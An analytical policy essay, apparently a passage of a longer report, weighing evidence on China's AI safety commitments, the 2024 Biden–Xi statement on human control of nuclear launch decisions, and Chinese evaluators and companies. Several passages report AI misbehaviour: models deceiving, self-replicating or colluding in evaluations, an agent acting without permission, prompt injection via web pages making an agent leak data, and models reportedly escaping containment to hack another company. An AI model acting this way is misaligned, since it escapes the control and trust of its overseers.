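China and the United States have each signed three of the four texts, so the number of signatures is little evidence of which country takes safety more seriously. Which text each country refused to sign matters more.

China's refusal in Seoul was unusual among the governments that took part. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), named 19 governments as main participants in the ministers' sessions, and all of them except China appear in its list of those that adopted the final statement. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, did not adopt the Seoul statement either,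 but the ministry did not name them among the participants, so they may not have attended.

The content could explain the refusal. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024), governments recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models and in promoting "credible external evaluations" of models developed on their territory. They also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. The risks they described include models that deceive people, get around safeguards or copy themselves without permission. The statement is not binding, but it goes well beyond the Bletchley Declaration because it sets out what governments should do about dangerous models and roughly when. A government that was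 worried about AI but unwilling to slow down might well sign the Bletchley Declaration and still refuse to sign the Seoul statement.

Another possible reason China did not sign the statement is that it refers to human rights law and "shared values". This explanation is less convincing, because China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions human rights three times.

China's exclusion from part of the Seoul summit could plausibly explain its refusal instead. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the organisers invited China only to the ministers' meeting and not to the leaders' session the day before. The ministers then adopted a statement "building upon" priorities that the leaders had discussed, so China would have endorsed the follow-up to a meeting it could not attend. China had just objected to "exclusive groups" and might have refused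 for that reason alone.

On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU agreed with several AI companies to work together on testing new models before and after release. China is not on the list in *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023). Reuters reported that Sunak called the participants "like-minded governments" and that China's representatives were not in the second day's talks. However, *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary on the University of Southampton's website, says Wu attended closed-door meetings that day. Either way, China's absence from the list is not evidence that it refused the testing agreement.

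Which other countries signed explains less, since nearly all of the governments that signed in Seoul had signed alongside China at Bletchley. In March 2024, two months before Seoul, China also co-sponsored a US-initiated UN General Assembly resolution on AI. Concordia AI noted that the resolution includes provisions on testing and on reporting misuse. Beijing was evidently willing to endorse an American text at the UN, where it has a full seat. A general dislike of multilateral agreements does not fit this record either, though China also declined a text at a military AI summit in September 2024, along with some 30 other countries, for reasons that Fox News described as unclear.

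That leaves content and venue as possible reasons, and the public record doesn't show how much each contributed to the refusal. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 40 percent of governments willing to accept limits would have declined in China's position, mostly because of the venue, and that 60 percent of unwilling ones would have. The refusal would then be weak evidence against China's willingness, lowering an observer's estimate of it from 50 to 40 percent.

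China's refusal to sign in Seoul also makes its other signatures a little more informative. If Beijing saw these declarations only as publicity, it could have signed there too and ignored the text, which nobody could have enforced. Its refusal suggests that it pays attention to what it signs, or at least to where it signs. If so, China did accept the Bletchley language about catastrophic harm, though acknowledging a danger is a much weaker commitment than accepting limits.

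China signed again in Paris, where the United States and Britain declined. It also sent a much more senior representative, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, a Politburo member who attended on Xi's behalf. Concordia AI saw this as a significant step up in diplomatic engagement, but found that the summit produced no concrete safety protocols. It is hard to tell from Zhang's attendance whether China sends senior people when the subject is development rather than danger, because the organisers in Seoul had not invited China to the leaders' session, and accounts differ on whether Wu attended the one at Bletchley.

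All three explanations for China's signature in Paris would also apply to a government unwilling to act on AI safety. The text mainly promoted AI development, as China's Initiative does. France was a comfortable host because it had already issued a joint statement on AI with China. And because more than 60 others signed while the United States did not, China could look like the more cooperative power without giving anything up.

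The New Delhi declaration is even weaker evidence. The text from the AI Impact Summit (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not mention frontier AI. Its 89 endorsers include China, the United States, Britain, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, reports that the American official Michael Kratsios said in Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI". The United States still endorsed the declaration, so China's endorsement cannot show that China supports global governance.

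Perrigo described China as "all but absent" from New Delhi. Its profile was low, but Vice Minister Chen Jiachang presented the Global AI Governance Initiative there again, and a Tsinghua scholar, Liang Zheng, contributed to a working group's results and to the summit's final documents, according to Liang's institute, I-AIIG (2026). *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, from the American policy institute IAPS, found the delegation smaller and quieter than in Paris and suggested the Chinese New Year holiday as one reason. China may have attended more because of its relations with India than because of AI. India's consul general in Shanghai called its attendance a sign of "growing positive momentum" between the two countries, according to NDTV's *China Joins India's AI Impact Summit, Signalling Thaw In Tech Diplomacy*.

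No summit in the series since Seoul has offered China a demanding text on frontier risk. Switzerland is due to host the next one. If the Swiss put thresholds and outside evaluation back in the text and gave China a seat in every session, a second refusal would be much harder to attribute to the venue.

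## What does the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons show?

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed, in the White House's wording, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had never made such a statement before, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

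The Lima statement is more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, because letting a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon would clearly break it. But there is little sign that either government wanted to do that. So although the statement is probably sincere, it is weak evidence that China would give up AI that it does want.

### The wording

The sentence doesn't mention AI, but both governments put it in a passage about AI, so readers can tell what it refers to. The word "maintain" implies that people already have control and should keep it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes the two presidents as agreeing that AI "should never be granted the authority to initiate a nuclear launch". That is a fair account of the sentence's purpose, but it is stronger than the text, which doesn't contain the word "never".

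China published two accounts the next day. The first, the Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same nuclear wording as the American version, except that the presidents "stressed" the need instead of affirming it. It omits the American lines on the need to address the risks of AI systems and on developing military AI in "a prudent and responsible manner". A few hours later the ministry issued a spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes both and changes "stressed" to "affirmed". The omissions in the first account therefore don't show that Beijing had rejected either point.

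Each government published the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons in its own name, in nearly identical English. It is therefore much better documented than the wider pledge on military AI that Scott Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting in 2026, a pledge that does not appear in the Chinese account. But it is still only one sentence in two summaries of a meeting, and Brookings pointed out that the mutual declaration was not a formal agreement.

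### How Washington got the line

The United States had sought a commitment like this since 2023. Deccan Herald reported that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, suggested that year that nuclear powers could require "a human in the loop" for the command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said that the United States, Britain and France had all committed to human control. The Japan Times (2024) reported that Dean urged China and Russia to do the same.

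The signs from Beijing that year were not encouraging. In July China ended talks with the United States on reducing nuclear risks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*). In September it declined to endorse the text of a military AI summit in Seoul (separate from the AI safety summit held there in May). That text called for human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use.

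Two months later Xi accepted the Lima sentence. A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its position since Seoul. Sullivan did not say directly, but compared the meeting with the previous year's summit in California: "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, Sullivan, 2024).

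The Seoul text covers "informing" a nuclear decision, which includes detecting an attack and advising the leader, and "executing" it, which includes passing on the order. The Lima sentence covers neither, so China may have accepted in November only the part of the Seoul text that it had never objected to. Or it may have preferred a bilateral statement with an American president to a document drafted by a group of mostly American allies. Some 30 other countries also declined the Seoul text, so the nuclear wording may not have been the obstacle. If Xi were offered the Seoul wording in a bilateral statement, his response would help to distinguish these explanations.

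In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) writes that the negotiation was hard and took more than a year, although the idea might look like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit". One reason he gives is that Chinese officials are generally sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk. The other is that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so an agreement with Washington would separate China from Russia on the issue.

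The Russian objection is the best evidence that China took a risk by agreeing to the statement, since doing so could have annoyed a powerful friend. But the risk was probably small. There is no sign that Moscow punished China for the statement, and in November 2026 Xi hosted Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. Sullivan also helped bring about the agreement, so he has a reason to present it as a difficult achievement. The talks may have taken a year because the promise was hard for China to make, or just as plausibly because Chinese officials were in no hurry and wanted something to announce at a summit.

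Even Sullivan didn't claim that the statement had prevented anything. He told reporters in Lima that he did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He was worried about the longer-term danger of two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. American intelligence doesn't seem to have been worried about a Chinese handover either. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, noted that a Defense Intelligence Agency report from the month before did not mention AI in its pages on China's nuclear deterrent.

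### What "the decision to use" leaves open

A nuclear launch is the last step in a long process, and AI could enter at any point. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank founded by scientists who had built the first atomic bombs, held a roundtable on the subject. The resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), lists eight uses of AI in nuclear systems, including weapons research and maintenance. The steps that matter most in a crisis are these:

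| Step | What AI might do | Does the Lima statement rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Combine satellite and radar data and report an attack | No |
| Target selection | Draft strike plans and revise them during a war | No |
| Decision support | Advise the leader or rank the possible responses | No, as long as a person chooses |
| Decision | Order a launch | Yes |
| Communication | Route the order to missile crews | No |
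| Automatic retaliation | Launch if the leaders are dead and preset conditions are met | Probably, but a government could dispute it |

China could keep its promise that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons even if machines supplied nearly everything that person knew. In one hypothetical case, a Chinese warning system reports an American attack at night. One AI model combines the sensor data and puts the chance that the attack is real at 97 percent. Another prepares three responses, two of which involve firing immediately. An aide wakes Xi, who has a few minutes to choose and picks one of the three.

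Participants in the FAS roundtable thought this kind of decision support could carry extreme risks. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, gives some reasons. People under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, and AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. An algorithm's menu of options may leave out the response that would end the crisis. In 1983, when a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported American missiles, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the report partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. A leader who receives a finished assessment may have no such reason for doubt.

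There is a decent argument for leaving these steps out. AI might make early warning more reliable by processing sensor data better, and the FAS participants thought that many of the risky uses had safer counterparts. A promise to keep AI out of the whole nuclear system would also be hard to reconcile with current practice, since AI is already part of some components, according to the FAS report. Although the narrow wording isn't necessarily evasive, it would let China use a great deal of AI in its nuclear forces without breaking the Lima promise.

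The statement also does not cover delegation to human officers. If Xi authorised a submarine commander to fire after losing contact with Beijing, a human would still be making the decision.

Automatic retaliation is harder to classify. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to guarantee a counterattack even if a first strike killed the leadership. A small crew in a bunker still had to make the final launch. A government that removed the crew could argue that a human had made the decision by switching the system on. "Maintain human control" surely implies that somebody can still stop the launch, but neither Washington nor Beijing has published a definition that would settle this.

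### Why nobody can check it

Sullivan gave the basic reason in his 2026 article. Another country can detect the signatures of missiles and warheads, but it is much harder to count algorithms, let alone work out everything an algorithm can do.

Inspectors checking the Lima promise would need to see the software in China's command centres and learn who can override it. They would also need assurance that the same software would be running in a war, because the army could replace it after they left. No nuclear power is likely to allow this, because knowing how a country's launch orders travel would help an enemy block them.

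Even full access to the software would not show in advance whether a leader would really make the decision or only approve a machine's recommendation, because that depends on what happens in those few minutes. Other countries might not discover a breach until the missiles were in the air, and perhaps not even then, since a missile looks the same whether a person or a machine ordered its launch.

Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, complains that the principle of a human in the loop has no agreed definitions, rules or means of holding anyone accountable. He proposes measures including regular reports by military officials on how they use AI in nuclear operations, and independent audits. If China adopted either, that would be much better evidence of its intentions than the Lima sentence, because China would be giving up some secrecy about its nuclear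 forces.

### Did the promise cost China anything?

AI Frontiers argues that it was easy for Biden and Xi to agree to the 2024 statement because neither would ever have considered giving AI control of nuclear weapons. In its view, leaders of any kind are unlikely to give up the most important decision they could ever make, and authoritarian leaders are the least likely to do so. In China, only Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, has the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The military benefits of handing that decision to AI also look small. AI helps armies find moving targets and strike them quickly and repeatedly, whereas most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance.

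China's traditional nuclear posture supports this argument. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it repeated the promise in its November 2025 white paper on arms control. Western analysts have long believed that it stores most of its warheads separately from its missiles in peacetime, under central control. A country that plans to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate later does not need to decide within minutes, so it has little use for a machine that can. If that is still China's plan, the Lima statement only describes what China was already doing.

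However, the plan may be changing. AI Frontiers puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads, against 3,700 for the United States. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on the Chinese military gave a similar figure for China and projected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says that a Chinese missile test in the Pacific in July 2026, the third since the 1980s, highlighted continuing uncertainty about why China is expanding its forces.

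The larger change for the Lima promise is in when China might launch its missiles. China has built hundreds of new missile silos. Silos don't move, so an enemy can target them, and the surest way to avoid losing the missiles inside is to launch them before the attack arrives. The Pentagon believes that China is working towards this ability, which China calls "early warning counterstrike" and others call launch on warning. Chinese officials could say that it is consistent with no first use because the other side would have fired first, but that is true only if the warning is correct.

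A missile takes about half an hour to fly between China and the United States. According to the Pentagon, Chinese satellites can detect a launch within 90 seconds and get an alert to a command centre in three or four minutes. Officers then have to confirm the attack, reach Xi, explain the options and pass on his order in time for the crews to fire. AI Frontiers notes that the time to verify an attack and weigh a response was traditionally 15 to 30 minutes, and that gliding hypersonic weapons, which stay hidden from sensors for longer, cut it to under ten minutes.

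Under these conditions a promise to keep a human in charge would start to matter, especially in China, where only one man can order a launch and an enemy might kill him before he does. China could let generals order a launch too, but that is politically risky for any leader who worries about his army's loyalty. Or it could build a system that launches automatically, which the Lima statement probably forbids. So Xi may have given up an option that a future Chinese leader would want.

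This argument is reasonable, but it suggests that China gave up only slightly more by making the promise. Shorter warning times mainly create pressure to use AI to detect attacks, assess them and prepare responses, all of which the statement allows. Letting AI also decide whether to launch would save perhaps a minute or two, and Xi would lose his own control over the decision. There is also no public evidence that China was considering an automatic system in 2024, and if it wasn't, the promise didn't require it to give up anything it wanted.

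### What the Chinese army wants from AI

China's army is interested in AI that helps commanders make decisions. AI Frontiers describes a decade-long programme of "intelligentization" that includes drone swarms, AI that aids decisions in rapid attacks, and a network that combines data from land, sea, air and space units. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 requests for proposals in which the army described the AI it wanted to buy. None involved using AI for nuclear decisions.

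Kimball, by contrast, describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into both their conventional forces and their nuclear command systems. The two accounts could both be true, because a nuclear command system includes sensors and communications, and a military could add AI to those without letting it decide anything.

The procurement study is good evidence about conventional war but weaker evidence about nuclear weapons, because China would be unlikely to buy its most secret software through published tenders. Still, an army keen to automate nuclear decisions would probably leave some trace in 9,000 documents, perhaps in a request for related research, so finding none is some evidence that China's army is not keen to do this. This fits with Sullivan's remark that nobody was about to hand over control.

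### Since Lima

Outsiders would not know if China broke the Lima promise in secret, so its public conduct can show only whether it is willing to repeat or extend the promise. China's record at the series of military AI summits that included Seoul is mixed. At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, China and the United States both endorsed a general call for responsible military use of AI. In Seoul, the United States endorsed the more detailed text and China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither country endorsed the outcome. China has therefore endorsed only the vaguest of the three texts, but its position in 2026 was the same as the American one.

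Xi and Trump have had several chances to repeat the Lima statement. Before they met in Beijing in May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that they could reaffirm it and perhaps go further. It argued that the statement had reduced fears that major powers might automate nuclear decisions, and had shown that they could agree on the subject. Trump said afterwards that he had raised "denuclearization" with Xi and received "a very positive response". Davenport found no mention of nuclear arms control in Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi's statement about the visit.

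Kimball wanted the two presidents to start talks on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems when Xi came to Washington in September. Instead, the presidents agreed to the incident channel and to a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which summarises both governments' statements, does not mention the 2024 Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

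Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting in November comes closest to a renewal, but he gave two versions of what Trump and Xi had agreed. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, which AsiaOne quotes from the same interview, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Both versions would cover a nuclear strike, but the second might not cover a single drone choosing a target. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported more than a week later that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

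On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi, Trump and Putin also issued a joint declaration, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026). The last of its four points reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration doesn't mention AI, although the Lima sentence would have fitted easily into that point. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, noted that the declaration sets no date for the dialogue and contains no arms control commitments. They added that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller than the other two countries'.

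There is no public sign that Xi and Trump have repeated the Lima sentence, but that is not good evidence that China has changed its mind. Both presidents would have to agree to a joint reaffirmation, and Washington may not have asked for one, since Bessent's version suggests it wanted something broader. In the three-way declaration, Russia's earlier opposition to similar language is at least as likely an explanation as Chinese reluctance. Beijing has not disowned the statement either. Still, China would lose very little by restating the line on its own, and doing so would be a small point in its favour.

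### The American side of the promise

The United States has put more of its commitment in writing than China has. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reported that the Biden administration included its own prohibition in a national security memo a month before Lima. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers. China has no known public equivalent. A Chinese law would reveal less about China's intentions than the American law does about America's, because no court or legislature could hold Xi to it. But a published military order would at least show that China had passed the promise on to the people who operate its missiles.

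Neither promise seems to have slowed military AI. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an "AI-First" strategy, which, according to the FAS report, tries to speed up the use of AI throughout the armed forces and treats that effort as a race. In the November interview Bessent said that the agreement with Xi had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. He saw no conflict between the two, and the promise is narrow enough that there is none. Both the United States and China can keep humans in charge of nuclear launches while trying to build the most powerful AI first.

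## What do China's safety bodies and companies do in practice?

Although the summit declarations and the Lima statement gave Chinese researchers and companies nothing definite to do, China now has a national network for AI safety, several programmes that test models for dangerous abilities, and a set of company pledges. This work is easier to check than a leader's intentions because it produces test results, published plans and released models. By late 2026 the testing had become quite serious, but there was little sign that it had kept a Chinese model off the market.

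### CnAISDA

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces CnAISDA back to the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes. Some well-connected Chinese experts wanted a Chinese counterpart. In June 2024 several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Over the following months, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing for the role, and a few websites claimed to represent the Chinese institute. CnAISDA launched in Paris in February 2025 as a network, so the government did not have to choose between the groups.

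CnAISDA uses Tsinghua University's address and phone number. Its members include Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the government think tank behind the company pledges. Most of them were already working on frontier risks. The exception is the China Center for Information Industry Development, an industry body under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Singer and colleagues thought it might be there to represent development interests.

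The leaders are eminent, and some are clearly frightened of AI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, told WAIC in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who advises the State Council, co-wrote a *Science* article that warned of an irreversible loss of human control. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been CnAISDA's main public voice, although its website did not list her in 2025.

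Fu wrote that CnAISDA was "established with government support". According to AI Frontiers, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, has confirmed this. It is still unclear which part of the government, if any, CnAISDA answers to.

In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA did not appear to have any staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its website existed only in English, which suggests it was mainly addressing foreigners. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA's primary function was to represent China abroad, and that the government probably backed it mostly because it wanted a part in global discussions. A government could set up a body like this for very little money, whatever it thought about AI.

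The British and American institutes also deal with foreign counterparts, but they test models as well. Britain's started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in 2025 models began to complete cybersecurity tasks that usually require ten years of experience, up from apprentice-level tasks in 2023. They also succeeded at more than 40 percent of hour-long software tasks, up from less than 5 percent. CnAISDA isn't set up to test models, though some of its members are.

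The American institute has been less stable. Its founding director left soon after Trump returned to office, and the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* (2026) reported that its head also resigned in July 2026. The United States and Britain still jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model from that month. The evaluation found the model roughly level with American frontier models from six months earlier, according to Risky Business' *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks*.

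CnAISDA has become more visible since its launch. It hosted the first WAIC plenary on AI safety in July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Little information has emerged about its staff or funding, and the clearest gains have gone to its leaders. Two of them hold senior posts in the AI safety working group that TC260, the standards committee, set up in March 2026. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is the chair, and Wei Kai of CAICT is a vice-chair. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

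Singer and colleagues had predicted something like this, expecting CnAISDA to matter mostly through the influence its members gained from it. But Zhou and Wei would have been obvious candidates for the working group anyway, so CnAISDA may deserve little of the credit. Staffing the incident channel with the United States would be a natural job for CnAISDA, but the two governments have not yet said who will do it.

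### What Chinese evaluators have tested

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with the first results of applying it. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark intolerable danger. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses a red line, its developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

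The researchers tested Chinese and foreign models in seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that runs outside human control
- strategic deception
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

No model crossed a red line, though some crossed a yellow one. AI Frontiers considered the work a significant step forward because earlier Chinese evaluations had paid little attention to strategic deception or weapons of mass destruction. The laboratory used the British institute's testing software. It updated the evaluations in February 2026 because, as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) explains, AI was advancing too quickly for the old results to stay current.

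The red lines don't bind any company, but a state-backed laboratory has written down conditions under which AI development should stop. This goes further than anything China agreed to at the summits.

Concordia AI also runs a monitoring platform that gives models a risk index in four domains. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* summarises the platform's first report, which covered 15 developers. Over the previous year the highest index had risen by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. The index stayed low for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. These were among the most capable models in the world, so the index evidently takes safeguards into account. The index for DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models spiked early and then improved for cyberattacks.

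The later results are more worrying. In the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform at WAIC in July and reported in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. A new version of a test can change the scores by itself, so that rise can't safely be compared with the 2025 percentages. The central government backs the conference where Concordia AI launched the platform, so the authorities evidently tolerate some unflattering numbers about Chinese models.

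CAICT is closer to the state, and its plans have run ahead of its testing. Its original AI Safety Benchmark, from 2024, covered harmful content, resistance to attacks, and safety in applications. Version 2.0, from February 2026, adds three more areas:

- frontier safety, which includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse
- safety in particular industries, such as energy, finance and transport
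- the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf

In 2025, however, CAICT published results only on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and on the security of coding models. Its first results for 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 cover only some of the new areas, and it hasn't said when it will test the rest.

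Companies also choose whether to take part in the tests. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an invitation to register. CAICT has traditionally left companies' names out of its results, so a company with a bad score isn't publicly identified. Loss of control does not seem urgent to everyone in the system. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a state-affiliated think tank had ranked it a medium-to-low priority.

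Chinese agencies responded much faster to OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly among Chinese users in early 2026, than they have to the risks of deception and loss of control. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions in web pages could make the agent leak data. The Ministry of State Security followed with a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and TC260 then drafted guidance on everything from installing the agent to removing it. China's safety bodies can therefore act within weeks when AI threatens data and networks. Their slower pace on deception and loss of control looks more like a choice of priorities than a lack of ability, though those risks are also harder to test.

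### What the companies promised

Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, made the AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find severe threats, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to set up internal structures for safety. They also promised to secure their data and infrastructure and to take appropriate safety measures for open-source projects.

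Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, pointed out that these pledges lack the central idea of the Seoul commitments, which was that companies would define red lines for dangerous abilities and say what they would do if a model reached one. Singer suggested that red lines may have seemed too restrictive at a time when the Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI.

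The pledges are still worth taking seriously, as Singer argued, because voluntary pledges in China can lead to binding rules. The industry alliance behind these pledges had produced recommendations and a joint pledge in 2019 and 2020, which became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

The companies reissued the pledges at WAIC in July 2025 under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek had signed in December but did not sign the new version. It may have lost interest in the pledges, or it may only have skipped the ceremony. In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed another set of commitments, on the safety of AI agents.

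The Seoul commitments are a better test, because outsiders can check whether a company has published a safety framework with thresholds. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, signed in Seoul, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed in February 2025. AI Frontiers reported later that year that none of the three had done what it promised. Zhipu still had not published a framework in the summer of 2026, two years after signing. Compliance elsewhere was also patchy, but improving. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of the year.

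Singer described the similar promises in China and the West as a "surprising consensus". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) objected that the Communist Party wants AI as a source of national strength, and that this goal limits what individual companies and scientists can do. The project's researchers also ran misuse tests and found weak safeguards at two of the companies that had signed the pledges.

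### How Chinese companies compare with American ones

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts included Yi Zeng of CnAISDA, but each expert's grades are confidential.

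| Company | Country | Overall grade and score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | D- | C- | F |
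| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

(The highest possible score is 4.3. The index gives OpenAI a C in its table of grades but a C+ in its text.)

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. The gap comes mostly from the top three American companies. Z.ai and Alibaba both scored higher than xAI, and they also scored higher than Meta on current harms, which covers benchmark results and real incidents. The reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results better than expected and credited it with properly handling an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. Z.ai was the most open of the three Chinese companies and the only one to answer the survey.

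All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, where the reviewers found little or nothing to assess. None had published a safety framework. The reviewers thought the companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative on safety. They described leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity" towards the most extreme risks. Z.ai and DeepSeek received lower grades than in the winter of 2025.

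It is hard to tell from the index whether a company is careless or secretive, as the institute admits. A Chinese company may run tests that only the regulator sees. The institute tried to allow for this by explaining Chinese rules to the reviewers. But secrecy isn't a good defence for a company that promised in Seoul to publish its plans.

Chinese companies have also done more since June. In October Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had set up a new safety department and that Kimi, Moonshot AI's model series, had new curbs on cyber offence. DeepSeek, which received an F, went further by commissioning Concordia AI to evaluate one of its models. According to the resulting *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 26 November, Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The two had agreed the fee in advance,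 and it did not depend on the results.

This is probably more informative than DeepSeek's signature on the 2024 pledges, since a company that commissions such a report risks embarrassment. But it doesn't show that DeepSeek would hold back a dangerous model. If "0813" in the model's name means 13 August, the report appeared more than three months after that version, probably too late to affect its release.

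### Broken American pledges and smaller Chinese budgets

Chinese companies can fairly answer criticism by pointing to the American record. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Transformer reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of containment during an internal test and hacked into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

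The contrast between careful American companies and reckless Chinese ones is therefore exaggerated. But American failures don't make Chinese companies any more willing to accept limits, and the Chinese companies in the index had not published any promise to pause.

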